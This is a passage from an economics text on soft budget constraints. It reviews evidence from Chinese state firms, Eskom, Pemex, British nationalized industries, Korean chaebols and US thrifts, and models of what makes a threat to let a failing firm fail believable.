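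Ding and colleagues found overinvestment in firms of every ownership type, but they counted a firm as overinvesting if it invested more than the median firm in its industry. By that measure, almost half of all firms overinvest no matter how good their projects are, so the finding is weak evidence of waste.

Their results on debt are more useful. Private firms with more debt were less likely to invest above the median, which suggests that lenders restrained them. Debt did not restrain state firms or firms affiliated with central or provincial governments, whoever owned them. One would expect this if banks thought a government would cover those firms' loans.

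Private firms tended to overbuild when high profits left them with spare cash. Wei suggests that managers of state firms may behave similarly, preferring to invest their profits rather than pay dividends to the state. This explanation assumes that managers want to expand and that owners have little control over them, but it does not require firms to expect a bailout.

### Who received the stimulus credit

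The Chinese government responded to the global recession of 2008 with 4 trillion yuan of extra spending over two years, equal to 12.6% of GDP. The central government funded 1.18 trillion and left local governments to raise the rest, which they did largely through financing vehicles. It also loosened the limits on bank lending. Loans to households and firms grew by 10.5 trillion yuan in 2009, about twice the 2008 increase.

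In *Credit Allocation Under Economic Stimulus*, Cong, Gao and colleagues (2019) traced which manufacturers received stimulus credit. They matched firms' accounts with confidential loan records from the 19 largest banks, which covered about 80% of bank lending to firms. The difficulty was separating firms that wanted to borrow more from firms whose banks had more to lend.

Some banks expanded much faster than others, and firms rarely changed banks. About 95% of new loans came from a bank that the firm had already borrowed from. The researchers therefore measured how fast each firm's existing banks were expanding their lending to firms in other cities and industries. This growth should have had little to do with the firm's own plans.

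During the stimulus of 2009 and 2010, an increase in the supply of credit raised borrowing 38% more at state firms than at private ones. Until 2008, new credit had favoured firms that produced more per unit of capital, but during the stimulus it favoured firms that produced less. Lending to state firms accounted for about 70% of this worsening in the allocation of credit, and lending to less productive private firms for the rest. The shift towards state firms did not reverse as soon as the stimulus ended.

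Banks in which the state held a larger stake did not expand their lending any faster, which is evidence against the explanation that state-owned banks were following orders. Cong and colleagues instead favour the explanation that lenders worry more about default in a recession and so prefer borrowers whom the state will rescue. Before the stimulus, loans to state firms and unproductive private firms had gone bad more often than other loans. This difference disappeared during the stimulus, as it would if governments were keeping such firms out of trouble. It could also have disappeared because public spending raised these firms' sales, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not test the role of guarantees directly.

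If they are right, it matters more whether the lender expects a rescue than whether the manager does.

The study leaves out most of the economy because it covers only manufacturers, which received just 23% of new bank loans in 2008, according to *Impacts of Monetary Stimulus on Credit Allocation and the Macroeconomy*. In *Monetary Stimulus Amidst the Infrastructure Investment Spree*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2020) used loans to all sectors and found that infrastructure spending weakened the effect of easier money on credit to private firms, which is consistent with the study's findings.

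Lending to less productive firms may have been reasonable in an emergency. VoxChina's *The Dark Side of the Chinese Fiscal Stimulus* notes that investment accounted for almost 90% of China's growth in 2009 and that the country escaped the recession. A plant with a poor financial return can be worth building if its workers would otherwise be unemployed, though this argument weakens once the recession is over.

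### Whether the roads and railways were worth their cost

Much of the stimulus went into infrastructure, and economists disagree about whether such projects pay off in China. In *Does infrastructure investment lead to economic growth or economic fragility?* (2016), Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared 95 Chinese road and rail projects with 806 transport projects in rich democracies. They concluded that more than half of the Chinese projects cost more than their benefits were worth, and that China kept to its budgets no better than the democracies did.

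The sample is small relative to how much China has built, and it relies on projects with loans from international development banks, which may not be typical. The projects also predate most of the stimulus. Estimates of benefits depend heavily on future traffic, since a road that is half empty in its early years may fill up as the towns along it grow. A 2019 World Bank study of China's high-speed railways was much more favourable, estimating that the network as it stood in 2015 would return about 8% a year.

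The two findings can both be true, because the early high-speed lines connected some of China's largest cities, and a good return on those lines is weak evidence of how later ones through poorer provinces would perform. Neither study tests whether the expectation of a rescue led to the construction. As with the Katowice steelworks, officials often wanted these projects for their own reasons.

### What changed after the first defaults

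On 21 April 2015 Baoding Tianwei, a power equipment maker in a large group owned by the central government, became the first state firm to default in China's domestic bond market. It missed about $14 million in interest on bonds worth $242 million, according to China Economic Review's *Manufacturer becomes first SOE to default on domestic bonds*. Three other state firms defaulted later that year. If managers had been relying on rescue, these defaults should have lowered *s* even at state firms whose own finances had not changed.

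Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *The Real Effects of Implicit Government Guarantee*, compared state firms with similar non-state firms before and after the Tianwei default. The state firms cut investment by 2.4% of book assets relative to the others. For a firm with assets of 10 billion yuan, that is 240 million yuan.

Zhang's article describes an earlier version of the study, which covered 2013 to 2016. In the 60 days around the default, state firms' bonds returned 1.53% less than other firms' bonds, so investors had evidently become less sure that the state would rescue these firms. The cuts in investment came mainly from firms whose managers had worse records of misconduct and lawsuits. Share prices also began to react better when state firms announced acquisitions, which suggests that managers were choosing acquisitions more carefully.

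These results fit the theory that expected rescue causes overinvestment, but firms may have abandoned good plants because lenders now charged too much, as well as plants they expected to lose money. Jin and colleagues found signs of both lost funding and greater discipline. The cuts were concentrated in firms short of finance, but they were also larger in badly governed firms.

State firms that borrowed from large state banks hardly cut investment. They may still have expected the banks to rescue them, or they may have had enough credit to invest as planned. Other state firms found new lenders. *Trade Credit and Implicit Government Guarantee* reports that after the default, state firms increased their borrowing from suppliers by an amount equal to about 2.3% of their liabilities.

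Zhang also notes that regulators were encouraging firms at the time to reduce their debts and cut inefficient production. If this pressure fell more heavily on state firms, they would have invested less even if they were as sure of rescue as before. It is harder to explain the better acquisitions this way. The study is still the closest to a direct test of Kornai's claim about investment, and it gives moderate support to the view that expected rescue had been causing some overinvestment.

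The defaults did not end investors' belief that the government would rescue state firms. Geng and Pan (2019), in *The SOE Premium and Government Support in China's Credit Market*, measured how much less state firms paid to borrow than other firms with similar bonds and credit ratings. Before 2018 the advantage was about 0.2 percentage points. In April 2018 the government restricted lending outside the regular banking system, and credit became scarce. The advantage rose from 0.28 to 0.98 points within one quarter and reached 1.54 points in 2019.

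Geng and Pan attribute state-owned firms' advantage with investors to expected bailouts, which are worth more when many firms are at risk. A standard model of default could not explain the advantage, but a model that included bailouts explained almost all of it. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they inferred the chance of a bailout from the government's shareholdings. Any other benefit of state ownership, such as easier access to bank loans, would have improved the model's fit in the same way.

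They also found that private firms were no longer more profitable after the credit squeeze, and that the private firms whose credit had deteriorated most went on to perform worst. This resembles Guriev's "bailout tax" on firms that are never rescued.

Later defaults made investors more selective. In November 2020 Yongcheng Coal and Electricity, owned by Henan province, failed to repay a bond with the highest domestic credit rating. Li and Zhang found that the extra interest investors demanded from weak state firms then rose by about half a percentage point compared with strong ones. Ronald Anderson, an economist at the London School of Economics, describes a policy of withdrawing implicit guarantees from private borrowers while clarifying the limits of guarantees for state borrowers.

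Investors seem to stop relying on implicit guarantees for one kind of borrower at a time. In September 2025 Tianan Property Insurance failed to repay a bond of 5.3 billion yuan, the first default of its kind in the Chinese insurance industry. Investors had long assumed that insurers' bonds carried an implicit guarantee (Caixin, *Chinese Insurer's Bond Default Shatters Implicit Guarantee Illusion*, 2025), and they continued to assume this through a decade of defaults by industrial state firms.

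### Debt relief and the campaign against excess capacity

Financing vehicles have received much more help than industrial firms. In 2015 the finance ministry began converting some of their loans into official local government bonds, and Beijing barred local governments from borrowing through the vehicles, but they continued to do so. In November 2024 the national legislature approved another conversion, which lets local governments issue 10 trillion yuan of bonds by 2028 to replace debts they had kept off their books. The ministry put these debts at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023.

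The local governments still have to repay the new bonds, though at lower interest and over a longer period. But the vehicles no longer owe debts that many of them could not have repaid, and their lenders get their money back. The government has again forbidden new hidden borrowing, but it has now converted such debts twice, so lenders have some reason to expect a third conversion.

In July 2025 China's leaders stepped up a campaign against "involution", their term for competition in which firms keep adding capacity and cutting prices until hardly any of them earn a profit. Its targets include the solar panel, battery and electric car industries. Many leading firms in these industries are private, so state ownership alone cannot explain the excess capacity. Local governments compete to attract factories and often support private firms too. If those firms expected the support to grow with their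 losses, their budget constraints were soft. But founders might also build too much with their own money if they hope to outlast their rivals in a growing market.

*Industrial Policy in China*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries cost about 4% of GDP a year and lowered productivity by about 1.2%. Both estimates include support that firms would have received whether or not they lost money.

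Loss-making firms that survive on new credit are a more direct sign of soft budget constraints. In *Resolving China's Zombies* (2017), IMF economists found that such firms had close links to the state sector and held a disproportionately large share of corporate debt. They estimated that closing or restructuring weak firms could add 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points a year to long-term growth.

The capacity campaign could harden or soften budget constraints, depending on how officials carry it out. If they let the weakest producers close, other firms will have less reason to expect a rescue. If they instead limit every firm's output to raise prices, customers will cover the weakest producers' losses and those producers will stay open.

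## State firms and rescued private firms in market economies

State firms in market economies buy most of what they need at market prices, borrow from private lenders and often compete with private firms. No planner decides how much the country invests. If such firms still keep expanding despite years of losses, central planning cannot be the reason. But *State Misallocation* notes that firm-level evidence on how state ownership affects whole economies is thin and mostly about China. For other countries, economists rely heavily on public accounts and individual cases.

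### What rescues cost governments

The World Bank's *New report reveals large presence of state owned businesses in competitive sectors* (2023) describes a study of 76,000 companies at least 10% owned by the state, across 91 countries. Their revenue averaged 17% of GDP where data existed. Almost 70% of the companies operated in competitive markets, and a significant share of those had soft budget constraints.

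A government that may have to rescue a firm has a contingent liability, a debt that arises only if some event occurs. *The Fiscal Costs of Contingent Liabilities* (Bova, Ruiz-Arranz and colleagues, 2016) presents the first broad dataset of cases in which such debts came due. According to VoxEU's *Two hundred budget surprises*, the dataset covers more than 200 episodes in 80 countries from 1990 to 2014, with an average cost of about 6% of GDP. Bank rescues account for the largest share of the cost.

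*Smoke and Mirrors* (Herrera Dappe, Musacchio and colleagues, 2022) reports that state firms caused 29 of the episodes in a later version of the dataset. These episodes cost 3.2% of GDP on average and 15% at most. The IMF's April 2020 Fiscal Monitor, using an updated version of the dataset, found that the most any government had spent in a single year was 16% of GDP on nonfinancial state firms and 18% on state-owned financial firms.

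These figures cover only large rescues. *The impact of contingent liability realizations on public finances* (Bova, Ruiz-Arranz and colleagues, 2019), the published version of the study, excludes any episode that cost less than 0.2% of GDP. Its main figures also do not subtract money that governments later recovered.

Herrera Dappe and colleagues looked for smaller rescues in the accounts of 135 state firms that ran power, roads, railways, airlines and airports in 19 countries from 2009 to 2018. The World Bank's *Can we have more infrastructure with fewer fiscal surprises?* reports that governments put in money to keep such firms going in 57% of the country-years studied. This support averaged 0.25% of GDP a year. At that rate, even without a major crisis, a country would spend 2.5% of GDP over a decade, not much less than the average large rescue costs.

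The IMF's *Assessing fiscal risks from state owned enterprises* (2022) gives a higher figure, above 5% of GDP for a sample of 80 countries in 2010–18. If that is the total for all nine years, it averages roughly 0.6% a year.

Herrera Dappe and colleagues also found that a standard measure of default risk helped to predict which firms would need support, which is a sign of soft budget constraints. But they subtracted any increase in a firm's assets from the support it received, to exclude money for new investment. Their figures are therefore good evidence that governments cover operating losses, but they don't show whether the firms overinvest.

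In the IMF's sample of 65 countries, private firms paid over one percentage point more in interest than state firms, after adjusting for size and sector. One reason may be that lenders expect governments to rescue state firms. In Kazakhstan, the growth of major state firms' balance sheets outside the formal budget averaged roughly 20% of state budget spending over five years, according to the IMF's *Republic of Kazakhstan* (2026). That is a lot of spending to exempt from the budget process, though some of it may have been worthwhile.

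Sumit Majumdar's *Slack in the state-owned enterprise* (1998) found that softer budget constraints went with lower efficiency among state firms in India. Slack is the gap between what a firm produces and what the best comparable firms would produce with the same inputs. If a mill weaves 80 bolts of cloth while the best mill with the same looms and workers weaves 100, the first mill has slack of 20%.

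This is what Kornai's theory predicts, but governments also give more help to firms that are already doing badly, so part of the link may come from inefficiency leading to rescue. The OECD's *Quantifying the role of state enterprises in industrial subsidies* raises the same difficulty, as it reports that state manufacturers tend to underperform financially despite receiving indirect government support. Slack may also consist of surplus workers or idle time, without any overinvestment.

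### Eskom's two power stations

Eskom, the state firm that generates most of South Africa's electricity, built too many power stations in the 1970s and 1980s and had a large surplus of capacity in the 1990s. A government policy paper warned in 1998 that the surplus would run out by about 2007. The government nevertheless stopped Eskom from building more stations, hoping that private companies would build them instead. They did not, and the government reversed its decision in 2004. Widespread power cuts began around the end of 2007.

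Eskom began building the Medupi coal-fired station in 2007 and a similar one, Kusile, in 2008. Each was to supply about 4,800 megawatts and, by early estimates, cost around 80 billion rand. By 2019 Eskom expected to spend about 145 billion rand on Medupi and 161 billion on Kusile, excluding interest. Medupi's last unit entered commercial service in 2021, about six years late, and Kusile's in September 2025.

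Eskom borrowed most of the money, much of it under a state guarantee of up to 350 billion rand. When it could no longer service its debts, the government rescued it repeatedly. In 2020 the IMF described a bailout worth 2⅓% of GDP over three years and warned that the cost might rise. In February 2023 the government announced a further 254 billion rand of debt relief, more than 3% of a year's GDP. It cut the total to 230 billion in 2025 and scheduled the last payment for 2028/29.

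South Africa had power cuts in most years from 2007 to 2024, so it is hard to argue that Eskom overinvested by building capacity the country did not need. A station can be worth building even if it costs more than it should. If a station is worth 200 billion rand to the country and costs 145 billion when it could have cost 80 billion, the builder has wasted 65 billion, but the country is still 55 billion better off than with no station. The real stations may have done worse than this, since wind and solar power became much cheaper during construction, but Eskom's planners could not have been sure in 2007 that this would happen.

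Much of the overrun came from mismanagement. Eskom had not started a large station for about two decades, began work before the designs were complete, and then had to repair thousands of faulty boiler welds. Corruption added to the cost. In 2015 Hitachi paid $19 million to settle American charges over payments to a company linked to South Africa's ruling party. That company held a stake in Hitachi's local business, which won boiler contracts for both stations. In 2020 the engineering company ABB agreed to repay Eskom about 1.56 billion rand over a contract at Kusile.

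Low prices and unpaid bills explain another part of Eskom's losses, though not the overruns. The regulator often allowed smaller price increases than Eskom requested, and by March 2025 municipalities owed Eskom about 95 billion rand. Jordan's experience suggests how much prices can matter. According to the IMF, its state electricity company received subsidies of almost 6% of GDP in 2014 and none from 2015, after it raised its prices and found cheaper fuel.

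The expectation of rescue probably mattered most after construction began. When costs doubled, lenders with a state guarantee had little reason to stop funding the two stations, and Eskom did not have to abandon one to finish the other. This resembles the Dewatripont–Maskin model, in which a backer refinances a half-built project that it cannot resell. Unlike the bad projects in that model, though, the stations may have been worth starting.

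The 2023 relief came with conditions, including limits on new borrowing and on building new power stations. Eskom made a profit of about 16 billion rand in the year to March 2025, its first in eight years. Since the state was paying much of Eskom's debt, this profit is weak evidence that the company's budget constraint had hardened.

### Pemex's new refinery and old oilfields

Pemex, Mexico's state oil company, has built too much while neglecting what it already had. In 2019 the government invited international companies to bid to build a refinery at Dos Bocas, in President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's home state, within three years and for no more than $8 billion. The bidders wanted more money and time, so the government rejected them and had Pemex build it. The president inaugurated the refinery in July 2022, but it did not produce fuel on a commercial scale until 2024, and most estimates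 put its final cost at about twice the limit or more.

Dos Bocas is more likely to be a case of overinvestment than Medupi or Kusile. Pemex's existing refineries were running well below capacity and losing money, and Mexico could import fuel. Supporters wanted the country to depend less on foreign refineries, which has some value. But experienced builders had told the government that the refinery would cost more than budgeted, and the government still went ahead. Like the Katowice steelworks, the project originated with the country's leader.

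Pemex's oil production fell from about 3.4 million barrels a day in 2004 to less than half that by 2025. Much of the fall was unavoidable because the giant Cantarell field was running out, but Pemex also lacked the money to develop new fields and maintain old equipment. By early 2025 it owed suppliers roughly $20 billion, and some had stopped work.

Taxes are a large part of the explanation. For decades the government took most of Pemex's oil income to pay for public spending, and Pemex borrowed to invest. Even a well-run company could have needed rescue under those terms. The government cut its main levy on Pemex from 65% in 2019 to 30% in 2024, so part of what analysts call support was lower taxes. Hungary's treasury had similarly taken more than its firms earned and then returned most of it.

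Corruption and fuel prices explain less of Pemex's debt. Prosecutors accused Emilio Lozoya, who ran the company from 2012 to 2016, of taking a bribe over its purchase of a fertilizer plant that had stood idle for years. He denied it. The plant cost about $275 million, little compared with debts of around $100 billion. When oil prices rose in 2022, the government held down petrol prices mainly by cutting its own fuel tax, so the treasury bore most of that cost directly.

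Pemex received around $80 billion in capital injections and tax relief from 2019 to 2024, by common estimates. In 2025 the government raised another $12 billion for it through a special bond issue, then issued government bonds to buy back some of Pemex's debt. The 2026 budget set aside 263.5 billion pesos, about $14 billion, for Pemex's debts. President Claudia Sheinbaum has said that the company will not need such help from 2027. After so many rescues, lenders have little reason to expect the support to end until she has refused a request for it.

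### British industries that could not borrow

The British government nationalized coal, railways, electricity and gas in the late 1940s and covered the losses of several of these industries for decades. In 1976 the Treasury began to set external financing limits, which capped the loans and grants each industry could raise in a year. Governments of both main parties were trying to reduce public borrowing, and loans to nationalized industries counted towards the total.

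All outside money counted equally toward the limits, so a loan for a telephone exchange that would soon pay for itself used up as much of the limit as a grant of the same size to cover a loss. British Telecom was profitable and wanted to replace its old exchanges, but the Treasury would not exempt its borrowing. This became one of the government's reasons for selling the company in 1984.

British Rail had a softer operating budget. From 1974 the government paid it a yearly grant to run passenger services that lost money, but limited its investment. Peter Parker, its chairman from 1976 to 1983, warned that the railway was approaching a "crumbling edge of quality". Spending on water mains and sewers also fell steeply in real terms from the mid-1970s, and recovered strongly after the government sold the water authorities in England and Wales in 1989. Stricter European pollution rules and higher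 water bills account for part of that recovery.

Suppose a railway has an external financing limit of 100 million and a yearly operating loss of 60 million. It can put 40 million into new track. If wages rise and the loss grows to 80 million, only 20 million is left for track. The backer still covers the whole loss, so managers and unions have little reason to contain it, but the railway invests half as much.

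British state firms sometimes invested too much rather than too little. In 1973 the government approved a ten-year plan, which ministers themselves wanted, to expand British Steel's capacity to more than 35 million tonnes a year. Demand collapsed, and by 1981 the whole country was producing less than 16 million tonnes.

### When softness leads to expansion and when to decay

A government can find it much harder to refuse money for losses than money for investment. If it does not cover a railway's wage bill, the trains stop within weeks and voters blame the minister, whereas postponing new track makes the trains a little slower each year, and the worst consequences may fall to a later government. A backer that knows it will be unable to refuse money later also has more reason to refuse at the start, as in the Dewatripont–Maskin model.

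Evidence from developing countries fits this reasoning. Herrera Dappe and colleagues describe governments that make state firms sell below cost without compensating them. The firms cover the gap by cutting maintenance and capital spending, which leads to breakdowns, urgent repairs and eventually a larger rescue. The World Bank found that infrastructure state firms asked for sizeable injections of funds during crises while cutting their capital spending.

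Decay is therefore most likely when one authority pays for both losses and investment under a fixed yearly limit. Expansion is more likely when a firm can borrow from outsiders who expect the state to repay them, as Eskom did, because the state does not have to provide the money until later. It is also likely when the state wants the project for its own reasons, as with Dos Bocas and British Steel.

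A country can overinvest in new facilities while letting old ones fall apart, since a new plant attracts more attention than a repaired one. In the developing countries that the World Bank studied, the ratio of capital to operating spending was seven times what it should have been for roads and four times for electricity.

Decaying firms can still have investment hunger. British Rail and British Telecom, for example, asked for much more money than they received. But investment hunger leads to overinvestment only if someone provides the money.

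### Korean conglomerates before 1997

South Korea's chaebols are conglomerates that founding families control, usually with only a small part of the shares. From the 1960s the government directed cheap bank credit to firms that expanded into industries it favoured. It also rescued firms. In 1972 it froze their debts to private moneylenders and cut the interest, and in the 1980s it arranged takeovers and easier loans for failing shipping and construction companies. It let some firms fail, notably the Kukje group in 1985, but many Koreans believed that Kukje was punished for displeasing the president.

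By the end of 1996 the debts of South Korea's thirty largest chaebols were almost four times their equity. Their profits were thin, but they were still building car plants, steelworks and semiconductor factories. Hanbo collapsed in January 1997 owing about $6 billion, much of it for an unfinished steelworks. Several others followed, and in December the government had to borrow from the IMF. Daewoo kept expanding on credit after the crisis and failed in 1999 with debts of more than $50 billion, one of the largest corporate failures in history at the time.

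Banks lent to the chaebols partly because they expected the government to prevent a large failure, and they also expected help themselves. The government eventually spent more than 150 trillion won repairing the financial system.

Expected rescue is not the only explanation. Subsidiaries guaranteed one another's loans, so a lender could rely on the rest of the group even if it expected nothing from the state. These guarantees also created a soft budget constraint inside each group, because strong subsidiaries backed weak ones. The controlling families gained status from growth while other shareholders carried much of the risk. Foreign banks had also begun making large short-term loans, and their withdrawal made the crash worse. But it is difficult to see why lenders would have lent so much for such low returns without some expectation of help.

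### American savings and loan associations

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money to homebuyers, mostly at interest rates fixed for up to thirty years. When market rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages. By 1982 much of the industry was insolvent with its loans valued at market prices.

The federal government insured the deposits, and in 1980 it raised the limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. The insurance fund lacked the money to close all the insolvent thrifts and repay their depositors, so regulators relaxed capital and accounting rules and left most of these thrifts open. Congress and several states also let thrifts invest in riskier assets, including commercial property.

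Like Guriev's official, the owners of an insolvent thrift could gamble for resurrection, because the insurance fund would bear the loss if an investment in an office block failed. Depositors could have stopped this by withdrawing their money, but their deposits were insured, so they looked for the highest interest rate. The insurer also charged every thrift the same premium rate regardless of risk.

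Thrifts' assets grew by 56% from 1982 to 1985, more than twice as fast as those of commercial banks. Some Texas thrifts doubled in a year. Developers used thrifts' loans to build offices and flats that had no tenants. Between 1986 and 1995 more than 1,000 thrifts failed, and the clean-up cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

Other causes contributed to the building boom. A 1981 tax law made property investment unusually attractive until Congress reversed it in 1986. Oil prices collapsed that same year, ruining many Texan borrowers. Some thrift owners were also stealing. But insured deposits paid for the losing projects and let insolvent thrifts keep growing.

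### Ownership or expected rescue

The table compares these cases by owner and by who could have refused to pay for new investment.

| Case | Owner | Who could have refused new money | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medupi and Kusile | State | Lenders, but the state had guaranteed much of the debt | Useful stations at far too high a cost |
| Dos Bocas refinery | State | The government, which wanted it | Probable overinvestment |
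| British Rail | State | The Treasury, which did refuse | Decay |
| Chaebols | Mostly private | Banks that expected state help | Overinvestment |
| Thrifts | Private owners or depositors | Depositors with federal insurance | Overinvestment |

State ownership was neither necessary nor sufficient for overinvestment. Private chaebols and thrifts overbuilt on a huge scale, while state-owned British Rail did not overinvest. Overinvestment occurred where funders expected someone else to bear the loss, or where a government wanted a project enough to ignore its cost. However, these cases are famous and economists study them because the losses were so large. They are evidence that expected rescue can lead to overinvestment, but not of how often it does.

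Ann Bartel and Ann Harrison studied Indonesian manufacturers from 1981 to 1995 and found that state firms did worse than comparable private ones mainly where the state firms received government finance or faced little foreign competition. Officials may have financed the weakest firms, which would make the effect of government finance look larger than it was.

Elisabetta Bertero and Laura Rondi (2000) followed Italian state manufacturers as the government became less willing to support them. Firms under pressure from debt raised their productivity and cut jobs, but only after budgets had hardened. The state owned the firms throughout, so a change of owner cannot explain the difference.

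The IMF likewise found that the productivity gap between state and private firms varies widely. Where people perceive high levels of corruption, state firms are one-third as productive as private ones, but in well-governed countries they are only 7% less productive. Cleaner government may not explain all of the difference, because the better-governed countries also have fewer state firms in industries such as manufacturing, where private firms do much better.

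State ownership still matters because it makes rescue more likely. Mongolian directors expected more help when the central government held shares in their firms, and lenders charge state firms less. Ownership also lets politicians impose policy burdens and order projects like Dos Bocas directly. A government can impose some of this on private firms too, as South Korea did, but it usually has to offer them cheap credit or promise help in return.

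## What makes a threat to let an organization fail believable

A backer cannot harden a budget constraint just by announcing that rescues will stop. In the earlier worked example, refinancing a poor project brings the state 0.5 and liquidating it brings 0.2. A ministry's promise to liquidate changes neither figure, so managers have little reason to believe it. Berglof and Roland (1998) compared several models of bank lending in transition economies and found the same problem in all of them.

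The threat is believable if the backer will prefer liquidation to refinancing when the organization fails, or will be unable to pay for refinancing. In the example, the state would prefer liquidation if refinancing became less valuable to it by more than 0.3, or if liquidation became more valuable by more than 0.3. The state can also give the decision to someone with different interests, or make sure that nobody has the money for a second payment.

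### Lenders who cannot refinance alone

Dewatripont and Maskin argue that a credit market of many small lenders can impose a harder budget constraint than a single large bank, even if all of them care only about profit. Suppose a failed project is worth nothing if it closes. If someone invests another 1, the project pays 3 with probability *a* and nothing otherwise. The first lender can raise *a* by monitoring the project, at a cost of 2*a*².

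A lender with enough money of its own chooses *a* = 0.75, which maximizes 3*a* − 2*a*². It then gains 2.25 − 1.125 = 1.125 for a further outlay of 1, so it refinances. It loses 0.875 over both payments, but by then it cannot recover the first.

Suppose the first lender has no money left, and an outside lender must supply the 1. The outsider can't observe the monitoring, so it must guess *a* and ask for 1/*a* after a success to break even. The first lender then keeps only 3 − 1/*a* of each success, so it monitors less. The table starts with an outsider who expects the effort a single lender would make.

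| Effort the outsider expects | Repayment it asks for after a success | What the first lender keeps | Effort the first lender then makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| 0.42 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | 6.67, more than the project can pay | Nothing | None |

The deal works only if the outsider correctly guesses how much effort the first lender makes. This requires 4*a*² − 3*a* + 1 = 0, which has no real solution. No outsider will lend, so the project closes, and managers who foresee this don't submit poor projects.

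With these monitoring costs, a single lender refinances any project that could pay more than about 2.83. Dispersed lenders refinance only if the project could pay at least 4, which is also the amount a single lender would need to recover both of its payments. Dispersing the loan therefore stops exactly the projects that would lose a single lender money overall. With other monitoring costs, the match would be less exact.

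Small lenders can drive large ones out of the market. Managers with poor projects apply only to lenders that might refinance those projects. Small lenders do not, so they attract only good projects and can offer better terms. If poor projects are attractive enough for outsiders to refinance, large lenders drive out small ones instead, because large lenders monitor better.

In this model, how strict a lender is depends on how much money it has available, whatever its total size. A huge bank that has already lent everything can be as strict as a small one, although profits from a good project may let it refinance a bad one. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that planned economies had soft budget constraints because the centre could always find more money, if necessary by printing it. A central bank that lends freely to banks in trouble would make them less strict in the same way.

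Borrowing from many lenders does little to make the threat believable if they all expect help from the same government. Korea's chaebols borrowed from many banks before 1997 and still overbuilt. The model also assumes that an outsider cannot learn how carefully the first lender monitors, but banks that regularly lend together may know each other well enough to tell.

### Better uses for the money

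A lender is more willing to close a failing project if it can earn more by lending the money elsewhere. Suppose a bank has 1 left to lend, and a failed project will return 1.2 if the bank refinances it and 0.1 if the bank closes it. With no other borrowers, the bank gains 0.2 by refinancing and 0.1 by closing, so it refinances. If it can instead lend to a new firm and earn 0.3 on average, it gains 0.4 in total by closing the old project, so it does.

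This discipline depends on the quality of new loan applicants, which is a serious problem in a country that has just left central planning. A bank that can't tell good new firms from bad ones may prefer to keep lending to old loss-makers whose factories it knows, leaving new firms unable to borrow. Berglof and Roland (1997) use similar reasoning to explain why soft budget constraints and credit shortages coexisted in transition economies, even after governments had brought inflation down and set up sound banks.

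Banks also need to have something to lose. In *Bank Restructuring and Soft Budget Constraints in Financial Transition*, Berglof and Roland model banks that prop up firms only because they hope the government will bail the banks out. Banks are more likely to do this when they have little capital, many bad loans and no collateral. A government can give such a bank more capital, but doing so repeatedly confirms the expectation of a bailout that the government is trying to remove.

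In 1993 Poland put new capital into its state-owned commercial banks and in return required them to set up departments for bad loans, settle those loans within about a year and stop lending to the worst debtors. Hungary instead recapitalized its banks in several rounds between 1992 and 1994, and each round gave bankers some reason to wait for another.

### Rivals that can take over the work

Ilya Segal's monopolist, described earlier, turned down a free cost-saving investment because the government would pay up to 40 to keep it producing. If a second firm could supply most of its customers, the government might value the first firm's survival at only 4, less than the loss of 5 it would have to cover. The government would then let the firm close rather than cover the loss, so the firm would make the investment and earn its profit of 10.

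Competition makes the threat believable here because it makes the threat less damaging to carry out. Nobody has to make a promise, and a new minister would reach the same decision as the old one. Competition also helps the government judge managers' excuses. If two railways bear the same policy burden and only one loses money, that railway's managers will find it harder to blame the burden.

In some industries, maintaining rivals that could replace a failing firm is very expensive. A country does not want two national power grids just so that it can let one fail. Rivals also need spare capacity, and they have to be healthy when the firm gets into trouble. If a recession ruins every steelmaker at once, none can take over the others' customers, and the government may rescue them all.

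### Regional governments that compete for investors

A local government can also have better uses for its money than a rescue. In *Federalism and the Soft Budget Constraint*, Qian and Roland (1998) model local governments that compete for outside investment. Money that a city spends on a rescue can't go to the roads and power lines that attract investors.

Suppose a mayor has 100 million to spend on either rescuing a brewery or building an industrial park. The rescue is worth 120 million to him, largely for political reasons, but only 60 million to the country. The park would be worth 90 million to the firms already in the city. If it would attract no outside investors, he rescues the brewery. If it would also bring in a foreign factory worth 50 million to the city, the park is worth 140 million in total, and he lets the brewery fail.

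The country loses because the mayor of the next city makes the same calculation. If the factory would have come to one of the two cities anyway, the competition for it adds nothing to the country's income. Each park costs 100 million and brings the country 90 million. This wastes less than the brewery did, but it is still overinvestment, which the local government has moved from factories into infrastructure.

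The discipline also fails if the mayor can find money elsewhere. If he can persuade the local branch of a state bank to lend to the brewery, he can rescue it without giving up any roads, and any resulting inflation spreads across the whole country. Qian and Roland therefore combine local budgets with central control of money. In an earlier paper on China, *Regional Decentralization and the Soft Budget Constraint*, they conclude that giving local governments power over money softens the budget constraints of both the governments and their firms.

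China's history fits this account fairly well. Beijing reduced local officials' influence over bank lending during the 1990s, and many local governments then closed or sold their firms. After 2008, local governments borrowed heavily through financing vehicles, and much of the money went into infrastructure. But Qian and Roland developed the theory with China in mind, so this history supports it less than a correct prediction about another country would.

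The size of a local government may also matter. David Wildasin's *Externalities and Bailouts* models local governments that neglect a public service until the central government provides it. In his simulations, large local governments are better able to extract such a bailout than small ones. This suggests that a country with many small local governments can refuse bailouts more easily, although small governments may be worse at building roads and running hospitals.

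### Rescue on unpleasant terms

A backer that cannot refuse to rescue an organization may still be able to make the rescue unwelcome. *Restricted Bailouts and the Commitment Problem in Federations* looks at a central government that rescues a region but sets its tax rates and orders it to cut spending. The region dislikes these conditions, so it tries harder to avoid needing a rescue. The threat to impose them is believable because the central government wants them for its own reasons, so it will not be tempted to drop them once the region needs help.

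The same idea applies to managers. In the earlier example from Schaffer's model, a manager valued his bonus at 10 and the effort of earning it at −3, and no bonus would make him work if he was certain of rescue. Suppose he also loses his job, which he values at 8, whenever the firm is rescued. He gets 7 if he works and at most 2 if he does nothing, so he works even though he knows the firm will survive.

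The centre will carry out a threat to dismiss a manager, like a threat to imprison him, only if it can finish the project without him. Dismissal also punishes managers who were merely unlucky, so capable people may refuse to run a risky firm.

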